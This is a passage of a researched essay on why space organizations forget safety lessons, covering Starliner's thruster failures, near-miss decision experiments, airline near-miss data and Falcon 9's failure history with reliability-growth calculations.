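
Every booster had the redesigned joint, so a manager under pressure could not easily leave it out. But at every readiness review, people had to choose again to treat an unexplained anomaly as a reason to delay the launch, even though the drawbacks of waiting were immediate and the risk of flying was uncertain.

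Technical fixes have a different weakness, because they protect only against the failure they were designed for. After Columbia, NASA removed the bipod foam ramps from the tank, as the Return to Flight Task Group reported. On the next flight, in 2005, a piece of foam weighing about a pound came off a different part of Discovery's tank but missed the orbiter. In *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says* (2005), Wayne Hale, who ran the shuttle programme, said NASA had not expected this to be one of the main risks. He said NASA's mistake was to think it understood why foam came off.

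According to Spaceflight Now's *Findings*, the Board had already concluded that NASA did not fully understand why foam came off and had no approved way to check the foam on a finished tank without damaging it. NASA was paying close attention to foam in 2005, so forgetting is a poor explanation for this failure. It had fixed one part without solving the general problem of foam loss.

### Starliner's thrusters

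The lessons of Challenger were tested again in 2024, this time without any deaths. Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the space station for NASA. It launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June for a mission of eight to 14 days. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The crew and flight controllers recovered four of them and docked. After further tests on the ground, NASA brought the capsule back empty in September. The astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

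The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports from NASA's investigation that thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier, uncrewed flights. The first, in December 2019, also had a timing system fault that left the spacecraft in the wrong orbit, and it never reached the station. On the second, in May 2022, it lost two thrusters on the way but still docked, according to *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*. Even before the 2019 flight, tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than engineers had certified them for. NASA accepted this risk for the crewed flight without settling whether they would.

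NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote to staff that the inquiries after the two uncrewed flights had often stopped before they reached the direct cause, and that investigators then applied a fix anyway or accepted the problem as an unexplained anomaly (also covered in NASASpaceflight, 2026). This closely resembles the treatment of foam, including the vent holes of 1990. Starliner's record also shows that a failure can leave lessons unlearned. The 2019 flight failed to reach its destination, but NASA and Boeing still did not find the cause of the thruster trouble.

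The investigators also found faults that the earlier flights had not revealed. The propulsion system lacked the required backup for the engine firing that brings the capsule out of orbit. SpaceQ (2026) reports that this flaw dated from early in development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.

NASA's investigation team finished its report in November 2025. The published version is dated 5 February 2026, and NASA released it on 19 February. That day, NASA also declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the loss of control near the station and the cost of the damage. Challenger and Columbia were also Type A mishaps, but the category includes any accident that costs more than $2 million, so the shared label doesn't mean the events were equally serious.

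NASA did not formally classify the Starliner flight as a mishap until more than 20 months after launch. Its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought that an earlier declaration would have made it much clearer who should decide how the astronauts came home. The investigators also warned that without a formal classification, the event might not enter NASA's mishap records, which would make it harder for the agency to learn from it. As with the foam on Atlantis, treating the event as less than a failure made it easier to leave its lessons out of NASA's formal processes.

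The organizational findings came from 66 interviews. According to The Space Review, some people felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. The report found that NASA accepted more risk because it wanted two companies that could carry astronauts. For 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch. The investigators found that the frequent launch dates caused stress and fatigue and limited the work on reducing risk.

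NASA made the cautious choice once the crew had docked. Engineers and managers argued openly, sometimes shouting, about whether the astronauts should return in the capsule, and NASA decided to bring it back without them. On the way down, a thruster in the crew section failed, leaving a single backup. The capsule landed safely, but if a crew had been aboard, one more failure would have killed them. NASA's decision is some evidence that the lesson of Columbia lasted, although the choice was easier in 2024 because another company's spacecraft could bring the astronauts home.

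Unlike with the shuttle, NASA was also buying a transport service with Starliner, and the investigators blamed its hands-off contract for leaving it with too little information about the spacecraft. The people who reviewed Starliner may have remembered Challenger and still lacked the data to apply its lessons. Isaacman spoke of "lost muscle memory" in NASA's engineering skills, which suggests he thought some ability had faded too.

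To repair Starliner, Boeing replaced the seals that had leaked helium with seals made of a different material. To prevent the corrosion that probably disabled the thruster in the crew section, it introduced a procedure to flush out leftover propellant and keep air away from the thrusters. NASA plans new thrusters for that section before Starliner carries astronauts again, so the remedy should depend less on staff following the procedure.

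In September 2026, NASA said the investigation had made 61 recommendations and that it planned to fly astronauts on Starliner again by 2028. Emily B (2026) reports in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* that an uncrewed flight is planned first, for January 2027. That flight will test changes meant to keep the thrusters cooler, but a redesigned valve will come later. The flight can show whether the thrusters work better, but it will provide much less evidence of whether managers have become more willing to delay a launch.

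### Why lessons fade

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue that organizations learn after a serious error because it draws their attention to safety. As the error recedes into the past, other goals compete for that attention and the organizations begin to forget, until another serious error starts the cycle again. On this view, a long safe period can make the next accident more likely.

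NASA's weaker response to debris between 1988 and 2003 fits this pattern, as does the pressure to finish Node 2 on time. The bipod foam losses of 1990 and 1992 fit it less well, because NASA accepted them soon after Challenger, when attention to safety should have been high. Managers may have been alert only to problems that resembled the last accident. Vaughan adds that the White House and Congress gave NASA too little money for its ambitions both before and after Challenger. If the pressure never went away, telling managers to remember the accident would not have been enough.

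A lesson can also be lost because nobody wrote it down. For *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers who develop flight software at a national space research centre, apparently the German Aerospace Center, where two of the authors work. The engineers' department supports about 15 space missions. The researchers compared these interviews with five more from defence, healthcare, manufacturing and car companies.

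All ten engineers said they had no formal process for reflecting on failures. Eight said recording lessons was informal and up to the individual, and half said people did not record them. Everyone had seen the same kinds of problem return, sometimes in another project or later in the same one. One engineer recalled a fault that the team had discussed five months earlier and then forgotten.

The department relied on one senior colleague for much of its memory, and all the engineers named him as the person to ask when they had a problem. This works while he is there, but the researchers found that knowledge was lost through staff turnover, as well as through lack of time and records scattered across several systems. The centre had wiki pages for lessons, but most of the engineers hardly knew about them.

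The study can't show how common these habits are in the space industry. It covers one department, and two of the ten engineers co-wrote the paper. Software faults are also usually far less serious than the loss of a shuttle. The engineers said that critical failures were more likely to lead to a proper review, so a department that forgets small faults might still remember a disaster. But a long run without disasters would give it little practice in reviewing failures.

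The interviews also suggest why technical fixes outlast other lessons. One engineer said the team studied a problem to fix it, not to learn from it. Some of the others treated the fix and the lesson as the same thing. The senior colleague described a questionnaire on what had gone wrong and whether it could happen again. He said that people should always use it but that he could not make them. None of the other engineers mentioned it.

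## Experiments on how managers judge near misses

Before the shuttle accidents, NASA accepted burned seals and falling foam partly because the shuttles kept coming home. It is hard to tell from these histories how much the safe returns affected people's judgement, because those people were also short of time and money. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions about risk at Georgetown University, tried to isolate the effect in experiments. They gave different people the same situation and changed only how it ended or what people knew about earlier lucky escapes.

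### One manager, three outcomes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate an imaginary project manager. The manager was in charge of an uncrewed spacecraft and had made several poor decisions under pressure of time and money. Each participant read one of three endings:

- The mission succeeded without trouble.
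- The spacecraft developed a problem after launch, but a lucky alignment with the sun saved the mission.
- The spacecraft developed the same problem, and its alignment with the sun caused the mission to fail.

Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and significantly lower after the failure. NASA staff and contractors showed the same pattern as students.

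The manager made the same decisions in every version, so a rater who judged only the decisions should have given all three the same score. By that standard, the people who read about the failure may have been too harsh, or the others too lenient. A rater could also treat the outcome as evidence of how well the manager had run the project. But that rater should have scored the near miss like the failure, because the spacecraft had the same problem in both and only luck separated them. Neither standard justifies rating the near miss like a success and the failure much lower.

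Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988, but their first experiment had only 20 participants. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated that experiment online with 692 people, after publicly registering their plan. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with heart pain. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Either the man or his doctor chose the operation, and it either succeeded or failed. Participants rated the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

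| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

These differences are large, roughly as big as the typical spread between one person's rating and another's. The bias also appeared among participants who said the outcome should not count, though the estimate for this group is less precise. Most participants thought it should count. Many people may therefore judge by results on principle, and reminding them to be objective would not change that.

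In the original experiment, each participant saw both outcomes, and some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer and colleagues showed each person only one outcome, which is closer to real life, where a review board also sees only one. A board could reduce the bias by judging a decision before it learns the result, although Aiyer and colleagues did not test this.

### Driving a rover through a storm

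The manager experiment shows how people judge someone else's luck. To test whether a near miss changes what people do next, Dillon and Tinsley had students operate a simulated Mars rover on a computer and paid them according to their results. All the students saw data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses.

Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, who also co-wrote the launch study, gave figures from a rover exercise of this kind in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), an article for managers. The forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, which had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half the participants learned that the rover had driven through earlier storms unharmed. In that group, 75% drove on, compared with 13% of those who knew nothing about the earlier storms. Even with only 16 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap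 this large about once in a thousand experiments.

Both groups said they knew the risk of wheel failure was 40%. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish the calculated risk, which is the number a person would write down, from the perceived risk, which is how dangerous the situation feels. In their account, people remember a lucky escape as a success, which makes the situation feel safer. They then accept a risk they would otherwise have refused, even though the calculated risk has not changed.

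Suppose that driving through the storm safely earns 10 points, wrecking the wheels loses 20, and waiting earns nothing. At a 40% risk, driving earns an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points, so waiting is better. A driver who feels as safe as if the risk were 25% would expect 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5 points, and would drive. This driver can correctly tell a colleague that the risk is 40% and still act as if it were much lower.

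But a participant who repeats the 40% figure may be recalling it from the instructions without fully believing it, particularly after also reading about several storms that did no damage. A better test would be to have participants bet their own money on whether the wheels would survive. If the near-miss group accepted worse odds on survival than the other group, its members would have lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

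### When a near miss should change the estimate

Lowering the estimate can be reasonable, depending on why no harm occurred. Suppose engineers think a rover's wheels are equally likely to be strong, with a 10% chance of failing in a storm, or weak, with a 70% chance. The risk of failure in the first storm is then 40%.

If the rover survives a storm, the wheels are more likely to be strong, because strong wheels survive 90% of storms and weak ones only 30%. The probability that they are strong rises from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 75%. The risk in the next storm falls to 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 70% = 25%. The driver in the earlier example chose to drive at this same risk, so driving on after a near miss isn't always an error.

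Suppose engineers can inspect the wheels after the storm. Weak wheels survive with a crack in 25% of storms, and strong ones in 5%. If the engineers find a crack, the probability that the wheels are weak rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) = 83%, and the risk in the next storm rises to 60%. The table shows that the same safe return can support very different conclusions.

| What the engineers know | Risk in the next storm |
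|---|---|
| No storm yet | 40% |
| The storm changed course and missed the rover | 40% |
| The rover survived a storm, no inspection | 25% |
| The rover survived, inspection found no crack | 13% |
| The rover survived, inspection found a crack | 60% |

In the second row, the escape is no evidence about the wheels, because the storm never tested them. In the last row, the safe return is a bad sign. An engineer who counts only safe returns would treat all four escapes alike.

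Participants in the rover exercise were told the risk was 40%, so they arguably had no reason to revise it. Dillon and Tinsley considered rational updating as an explanation, but favoured lower perceived risk. Even so, if participants did not know whether the 40% figure already accounted for the earlier storms, it would have been sensible to become somewhat more willing to drive. The experiment is therefore better evidence that past near misses influence people than that all of this influence is a mistake.

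The experiments also use a narrow definition of a near miss. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) include only good outcomes that depended on chance and exclude cases where someone's last-minute effort prevented a disaster. Such a case can be evidence that a safeguard works, although the organization would still need to know why it had to rely on that safeguard.

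### Disasters that almost happened

A near miss can also make people more careful. In later experiments, Dillon, Tinsley and others distinguished "resilient" near misses, which suggest that the system can cope, from "vulnerable" ones, which show how close it came to disaster. In an article on PreventionWeb, a United Nations website about disaster risk, the researchers give the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of where some trees happened to grow. Its owner might decide that the house is safe, or that the next mudslide will destroy it.

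Tinsley and colleagues tested this distinction with scenarios about hurricanes threatening homes and Caribbean cruises, and about an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. People took more risks when they saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

The experiments show that wording affects decisions, so the wording of an anomaly report may affect what its readers do. "The backup seal held" and "the main seal failed" can describe the same flight, but the second is more likely to make a manager ask questions. The choice of wording should depend on the evidence about why the system survived. In the wheel example, the more alarming wording would suit the rover with the crack but mislead people about the rover without one.

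Dillon, writing as Dillon-Merrill, applies the same finding to risk numbers in *How near misses* (2020). She argues that people with different near-miss experiences will react differently to the same stated probability and costs. She suggests also telling people reassured by past near misses about the harm that could follow.

### Which near misses airlines learn from

Airlines have more at stake than students in an exercise, and they have unusually good records of near misses. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used US airline records from 1990 to 2007 to test whether safety improved after near misses. Their regressions compared each airline with its own past.

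Airlines became safer after their own and other airlines' accidents. They also learned from near misses with an obvious danger, but not from near misses that seemed harmless. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), the obviously dangerous near misses included kinds of event that had caused accidents before, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings. Those that seemed harmless included an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have stopped.

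Madsen praised airlines for paying more attention to near misses than any other industry, but said they might be overlooking ones that seemed harmless, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). He was concerned that they watched for the causes of past accidents and paid too little attention to possible causes of future ones.

Another explanation is that there was less to learn from the harmless events. The study uses the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of an incident. As Georgetown McDonough School of Business quotes it, this covers any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected" safety. It is much broader than the definition in the experiments and can include events in which a safeguard worked as designed and luck played little part. If many of the harmless incidents were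 of this kind, airlines were right not to change much after them.

Minor incidents can also seem more informative than they are when people look back after an accident. In a 2023 article, Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. But even if every accident followed a near miss, only one in a thousand similar incidents might lead to an accident. An airline would then have to investigate a thousand incidents to find the dangerous one, unless it had another way to identify it.

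Bennett and Snyder's objection to learning regressions could affect the result for an airline's own accidents, but it applies less directly to the more important finding here, the contrast between obvious and harmless near misses. That contrast also agrees with the launch study, where organizations learned more from large failures than from small ones.

### What helps people recognize near misses

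The airline results raise the question of whether an organization can get its staff to notice the less obvious near misses. Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues (2016) studied this using a database of anomalies during NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. Design World reports that NASA was more likely to recognize near misses, instead of counting them as successes, when its leaders stressed both the project's significance and safety.

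Both conditions could plausibly help. People who think a mission matters have a reason to look closely at a flaw, and people who think their managers care about safety have less reason to keep quiet about it. In BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, one of the researchers said managers have to back up what they say about safety, because employees are good at noticing what managers really value.

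Still, the study observed NASA missions and did not assign them to different leaders at random. A prominent mission may have more staff watching its data, who would find more anomalies whatever its leaders said. A rise in reports can also mean that more things are going wrong. A manager who sees few reports should not assume that a project is safe.

Emphasizing a project's importance without equally emphasizing safety may even make things worse. On Starliner, for example, NASA accepted more risk partly because the project was important.

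Recognizing a near miss is also only the first step. NASA formally logged several losses of shuttle foam as anomalies and then closed them without a fix. Claims Journal reports a more specific suggestion from Madsen, that airline staff look at events the industry once considered unacceptable but that have since become common. This might help catch the normalization of deviance, but the advice is based on the airline study's findings and was not tested in the study.

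### Replications and mixed results

Much of the evidence comes from Dillon, Tinsley and their collaborators, so independent tests matter. Nobody appears to have published a preregistered replication of the manager or rover experiment. The closest work is *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021), which reports four studies on how abstractly people think about a near miss.

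People who thought in more abstract terms judged a project manager responsible for a near miss more harshly, while people whom Kirshner prompted to think about concrete details were more lenient. A further study of decisions about natural disasters supported his explanation that details of the latest case lead people to neglect the base rate, meaning how often such situations end badly. This differs slightly from Dillon and Tinsley's account, in which people feel safer after a near miss, but the two are compatible because someone can know the base rate and still give it too little weight.

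Kirshner's results support the view that how people think about a near miss affects how they judge it. The experiments were not designed to measure the original effect again, so they provide little evidence about whether a repeat of the rover exercise would find a gap as large as 75% to 13%. The outcome-bias replication provides stronger evidence about outcome bias, but it compared success with failure and had no near-miss condition.

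Research on farmers is less consistent. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a paper on how Irish agricultural students perceive injury risk, reviews studies in which farmers became more cautious after a near miss and others in which they felt safer or more in control. It cites three studies for both conclusions, so its review doesn't show which reaction is more common. It also mentions evidence that the extra caution can fade. Both reactions would make sense if some farmers saw their escape as proof of skill and others saw it as a warning.

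Gambling researchers use the term "near-miss effect" differently, for the idea that almost winning makes people keep playing. In a series of experiments for a University of Alberta thesis, Yong found no evidence that near misses made people persist, and concluded that the effect is probably not real. This is not a failure to replicate Dillon and Tinsley, because Yong studied people who had almost won rather than a rover that had almost failed.

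### From a short exercise to a launch decision

A student with a simulated rover works from a short text and a fixed probability, with a small payment at stake. An engineer preparing for a launch, however, can inspect parts, order tests and ask colleagues why a component survived. These steps supply information that the exercise leaves out, and in the wheel example they moved the risk from 25% to either 13% or 60%.

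Professional experience alone does not seem to remove the effect. The manager experiment included NASA participants, and Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes hurricane studies by Dillon, Tinsley and others with both risk professionals and members of the public. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss made less protective decisions about flood insurance or evacuation. These professionals may still do better at work, where they have data, colleagues and procedures.

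The experiments may also exaggerate how much a near miss affects real decisions, if people react more strongly to imagined near misses than to real ones. Reinhardt's *Imagining Worse than Reality* found that survey respondents reacted more strongly to hypothetical hurricanes than people who had evacuated from actual hurricanes did to theirs. But someone who lived through a real near miss, or staked a career on one, might find it more reassuring than a paragraph on a screen.

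How well the experiments apply to a launch also depends on who is deciding. Before the Challenger accident, Thiokol's engineers could study the damaged seals themselves, while officials at NASA headquarters sometimes saw only a one-chart summary. Senior managers often have to decide from a summary like that and a record of past flights, which is much closer to the information the rover students had.

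## Falcon 9: a long success run and the failures of 2024

Students in the rover exercise knew only that earlier rovers had survived, but SpaceX's engineers can take apart much of what comes back from a Falcon 9 flight, because the rocket's lower stage, or booster, usually lands and flies again. The Falcon 9 is also the world's busiest rocket, with 706 launches by autumn 2026. Together, the returned hardware and the number of launches make it the best case for the view that an organization can learn from frequent success.

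| Version | In service | Launches | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2010–2013 | 5 | One partial failure (2012) |
| 1.1 | 2013–2016 | 15 | One (June 2015) |
| Early Full Thrust | 2015–2018 | 36 | None in flight, but one rocket exploded on the pad (2016) |
| Block 5 | Since 2018 | 650 | One (July 2024) |

Two of the three launch failures came in the first 20 flights. If the three failures were spread at random over the 706 launches, the chance of at least two coming that early would be less than 1 in 400, so the failure rate almost certainly fell. The table does not show whether learning from successes or from failures lowered it.

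### The loss of June 2015

On 28 June 2015, a Falcon 9 carrying cargo to the space station broke up about 139 seconds into its flight. Three weeks later, SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, told reporters that "the company became maybe a little bit complacent" (Wall, 2015, *SpaceX 'Complacent' Before Rocket Explosion, Elon Musk Says*). The Christian Science Monitor's *SpaceX explosion* gives the quotation without the "maybe".

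By then, SpaceX had gone 20 launches without losing a rocket. Its last failure was of the smaller Falcon 1, in August 2008. Its staff had since grown from about 500 to 4,000, so most had only seen success. Before each launch, Musk emailed the whole company to ask for any reason to delay. He said that by the 20th email, people just thought he was being paranoid again.

Musk was in a good position to notice complacency, but he was explaining the accident in hindsight, and the physical evidence only partly fits his account. Metal struts held down bottles of high-pressure helium inside the upper stage's oxygen tank. SpaceX's *CRS-7 Investigation Update* (2015) reported that one strut had probably broken under 2,000 pounds of force, though it was certified for 10,000. The tank burst less than a second later.

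SpaceX thought a defect in the metal was the most likely cause. In NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018), an independent team considered manufacturing damage and faulty installation just as credible. The team also found that SpaceX had made a design error by using an industrial-grade steel part without adequate testing and disregarding the manufacturer's advice to allow a fourfold safety margin.

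SpaceX had flown these struts on every earlier Falcon 9, so it chose them before any success could have made people complacent. The later run of successes may have given nobody a reason to question the choice. After the accident, SpaceX tested thousands of similar struts and several broke well below their rating, so it could have found the weakness by testing them on the ground before the flight.

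SpaceX pointed out that several thousand of the struts had flown before. For the rocket as a whole, this is the same evidence as 18 successful flights, though it sounds like much more. Each rocket carried several hundred struts, so a low risk per strut could still add up to a high risk per flight. Eighteen flights without a loss put the 95% upper bound on the risk per flight at 15%.

Chew (2015) reported that Musk also wanted to search the data from earlier flights for near misses. This is a sensible way to learn more from past successes, but sensors do not always detect a problem in advance. NASA's team found no sign of gradual deterioration in the readings before the tank failed.

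### The pad explosion and the run that followed

In September 2016, a Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad during fuelling for an engine test, destroying its satellite. A helium bottle had failed again, but this time a stronger strut could not have prevented it. Each bottle had a thin aluminium liner wrapped in carbon fibre. Very cold oxygen had probably collected in buckles in the liner, where friction or breaking fibres could ignite it, according to *SpaceX Completes Rocket Explosion Investigation, Aims for Jan. 8 Launch*. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX says failure of helium storage tank caused September rocket explosion* (2017) reports that Musk described the cause as new in the history of rocketry.

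SpaceX used its past successes to choose a remedy. In its final statement, carried by SpaceRef, it said crews would load warmer helium and return to an earlier procedure that had worked more than 700 times. Those loadings gave engineers good evidence about which conditions the bottles could tolerate, though they could not explain the explosion. In January 2018, NASA's safety advisers still recommended that NASA not certify SpaceX to carry astronauts until the bottles were better understood, according to *Safety Panel Raises Concerns about SpaceX Falcon 9 Pressure Vessel*.

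The Falcon 9 then completed more than 320 launches in a row without a failure, or more than 330 if we count from June 2015 and exclude the explosion on the pad. The run followed two accidents in 15 months, both of which SpaceX investigated at length. Someone who thinks organizations learn mainly from failure could credit the whole run to those investigations.

### What returned boosters can teach

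Schenewerk (2018), testifying to Congress for SpaceX, said reuse gave the company "invaluable insight" because it could inspect and analyse hardware that had flown.

Suppose a new rocket has a hidden defect. On each flight, the defect has a 2% chance of destroying the rocket and a 20% chance of leaving visible damage but doing no other harm. If rockets are never recovered, engineers discover the defect only when it destroys one, which takes 50 flights on average. If they inspect every returned rocket, they discover it after four or five flights on average, with a ten in eleven chance of finding it before it destroys a rocket.

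Now suppose the rocket has flown 24 times without a loss:

| What engineers do after each flight | Chance of failure on the next flight |
|---|---|
| Cannot inspect the rocket | 9.6% |
| Inspect it and fix each defect they find | Less than 0.1% |
| Inspect it and accept the damage | 9.6% |

All three rows have the same success run. The last row resembles the shuttle before Challenger, when NASA recovered the boosters, saw the burned seals and kept flying. The second row is optimistic because it assumes that engineers recognize all visible damage and that their repairs cause no new problems.

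Falcon 9 boosters have made more than 650 repeat flights, and on all of them the booster carried the upper stage safely to separation. Schenewerk said in 2018 that a Block 5 booster could fly up to ten more times with inspections but no refurbishment. One booster has now flown 37 times. SpaceX may have raised the limit because inspections found less wear than it expected. But a higher limit is not proof of learning, since NASA also extended the life of shuttle turbine blades after they had cracked. Whether SpaceX learned from the repeat flights depends on what the inspectors found and whether the company would have grounded a booster because of their findings.

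Falcon 9's upper stage is not recovered, so engineers cannot inspect it after flight as they can a returned booster. Since 2012, when a booster engine failed and a secondary satellite ended up in the wrong orbit, every Falcon 9 failure that lost a payload has started in the upper stage. This hints that inspection matters, since the same company builds both stages and flies them equally often. But the difference could also arise because the upper stage has one engine, compared with the booster's nine, and often has to restart it in space.

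### Reliability-growth models

Engineers describe this kind of improvement with reliability-growth models, in which the failure rate falls as people find and fix defects. Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling*, applied one to the Falcon 9 after its 2015 failure. If reliability is improving, the chance of failure on flight T is:

p = α × T^(−β)

Here α is the chance of failure on the first flight and β is the speed of improvement. The formula has the same shape as the experience curve for costs. With α at 30% and β at 0.5, the risk falls to 15% on the fourth flight, 6% on the 25th and 3% on the 100th. Everett and Dezfuli estimated β at 0.41 for the shuttle and 0.50 for two other American rockets, the Atlas V and Delta IV.

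In practice, reliability improves in steps. Fixing one of the five defects in the earlier example would cut the risk from 9.6% to 7.8%. The curve flattens because the defects that most often cause trouble tend to show up first, leaving the rare ones.

At the time, Falcon 9 had 18 successes followed by a failure, if the partial failure of 2012 counts as a success. Taken alone, this record suggested the rocket was getting slightly worse. Everett and Dezfuli combined it with the experience of other rockets and concluded that the late failure was probably bad luck. They forecast a 93.8% chance of success on the next flight, rising to 95% by the 40th.

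NASA wanted the risk of losing a crew during ascent to be no more than 1 in 1,000. If the escape system worked 85% of the time, the rocket had to be 99.3% reliable. Everett and Dezfuli gave the Falcon 9 a 6% chance of being that reliable by its 40th flight. Even if every later flight succeeded, their average estimate of its reliability would not reach 99.3% until flight 129.

Every flight did succeed until July 2024, long after flight 129. If each flight had a constant 95% chance of success, the chance of no failures from flight 20 to flight 128 would be less than 1 in 250. The rocket therefore either improved faster than expected or was better to begin with. It is hard to tell which from the model, because a long run of successes also raises the estimated chance of success for earlier flights. Successes up to flight 129 would raise the estimate for flight 20 from 93.8% to 98.1%.

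Everett and Dezfuli also calculated what their model would have predicted before each of the first 19 flights. By the eighth flight, a run of successes had raised the estimate above what the full record later supported, so even a careful analyst could have become overconfident.

Like the experience curve, the model does not settle whether success or failure teaches more, because it leaves out how engineers found each defect.

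### The failure of July 2024

On 11 July 2024, a Falcon 9 took off from California with 20 of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites. During the upper stage's first engine burn, the broadcast showed ice building up around the engine. Liquid oxygen was leaking from a cracked sense line, a small tube connected to a pressure sensor. Engine vibration had fatigued the tube, and the clamp meant to secure it was loose, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches Falcon 9 return to flight mission* (2024).

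The first burn finished normally. By the second burn, the leak had chilled the engine so much that ignition fluid reached the chamber too slowly. The engine started violently, which damaged it. The stage still released the satellites, but their orbit was too low and they burned up in the atmosphere.

The sense line was unnecessary. SpaceX had added it for another customer's mission and left it in the design, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Falcon 9 Returns to Flight in Record Time* (2024). Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, said NASA had also looked at the change and seen no problem. He suggested that SpaceX had approved the change partly because it resembled earlier hardware, and had not tested it as thoroughly as it should have.

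SpaceX asked the FAA on 15 July for permission to resume flights before the investigation ended, according to Scientific American's *After Falcon 9 Rocket Anomaly, SpaceX Seeks Rapid Return to Flight* (2024). The FAA agreed ten days later, after finding that the failure had not endangered the public, which is a narrower test than whether the next mission would succeed. SpaceX removed the line and sensor, tested the change in Texas, and launched again on 27 July.

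Sarah Walker, a SpaceX manager, said frequent launches had helped the company find the cause quickly. SpaceX tries to keep every rocket the same, so that data from each flight apply to the next. This is a good argument for learning from success, because engineers can spot an abnormal reading more easily when they have hundreds of normal ones. But SpaceX departed from that policy when it added the sense line, and earlier flights were no evidence that the line was safe.

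The remedy seems to have worked. The Falcon 9 has since launched about 350 times without another launch failure, slightly more than in the run that ended in July 2024.

### Anomalies from August 2024 to July 2026

The rocket has had other trouble since, though none of it cost a payload:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | A booster crashed while landing on a ship |
| September 2024 | The upper stage from a crewed launch fell outside its target area |
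| February 2025 | An upper stage failed to leave orbit as planned and later fell over Poland |
| March 2025 | A booster caught fire after landing and toppled over |
| February 2026 | An upper-stage engine failed to ignite for the burn that would have brought it down |
| July 2026 | A launch stopped just after the engines ignited |

How serious these events look depends on what one expects of the rocket after it has delivered its payload. After the August crash, a SpaceX vice president said it involved only the booster's recovery and had posed no risk to the mission (Zafar, *SpaceX’s Falcon Program VP Says Landing Mishap Did Not Threaten Public Safety*). It is harder to say the same of the March 2025 fire, because it began with a fuel leak in an engine also used for the ascent.

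In *SpaceX grounds its Falcon 9 rocket after a problem*, Wall (2026) counted the March fire as the only significant anomaly of 2025. That count leaves out the stage that fell over Poland, where police collected several of its tanks. The satellites reached orbit, so the launch was not a failure, but people under the falling stage might not consider it a success.

The July 2026 launch abort differed from the earlier cases because a safeguard kept the rocket on the ground when something was wrong. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX suffers rare, last-second Falcon 9 rocket launch abort* (2026) describes the nine engines igniting briefly and then shutting down.

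### Complacency, chance or deliberate risk

SpaceNews reported that Kent Rominger, a member of NASA's safety panel, went through the first three problems of 2024 at a meeting that October. He warned SpaceX and NASA not to let the high pace of flights cloud their judgement. Another member, Charlie Precourt, called that pace "a gift in terms of data".

Three events in under three months could easily have happened by chance. The failure of July 2024 and the next five anomalies happened over about 240 launches, or roughly one in 40, and the first three came within about 25 launches. If six events fell at random among 240 launches, at least three of them would fall that close together nearly 40% of the time. This calculation is rough because the list may be incomplete. At 165 launches a year, a steady rate of one in 40 would produce about four such events annually.

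According to Aerospace News (2026), the repeated trouble with upper stages suggests a persistent hardware problem. But the known causes differ. A cracked sense line led to the failure in July 2024, and a gas bubble in a tube stopped the engine from igniting in February 2026. The upper stage may have many ways to fail, which would fit with engineers never getting one back to inspect.

SpaceX's deliberate risk-taking may well explain the gas bubble. Its *Starlink 352 Group 17 32 Press Kit* (2026) says the company had been testing different ways of chilling the engine before the final burn, but only after the Starlink satellites had been safely deployed. SpaceX wanted to bring every upper stage down, because 13 of 134 had stayed in orbit in 2024. SpaceNews' *Falcon 9 returns to flight after upper stage engine investigation* notes that SpaceX linked the bubble to these tests but did not explain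 what caused it.

Falcon 9 flew again five days after the anomaly. NASA then cleared it to carry astronauts because the upper stage uses a different deorbit procedure on crewed missions, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches return to flight Falcon 9 mission following brief stand down* (2026).

SpaceX had no reason to take a risk on a part it did not need, so deliberate risk-taking does not explain the July 2024 failure. The six events as a group also do not show that SpaceX took more risks on cheap missions. Five of them happened on Starlink flights, but Starlink flights made up about 70% of Falcon launches in the first seven months of 2024. At that share, at least five of six random events would fall on Starlink flights about 42% of the time.

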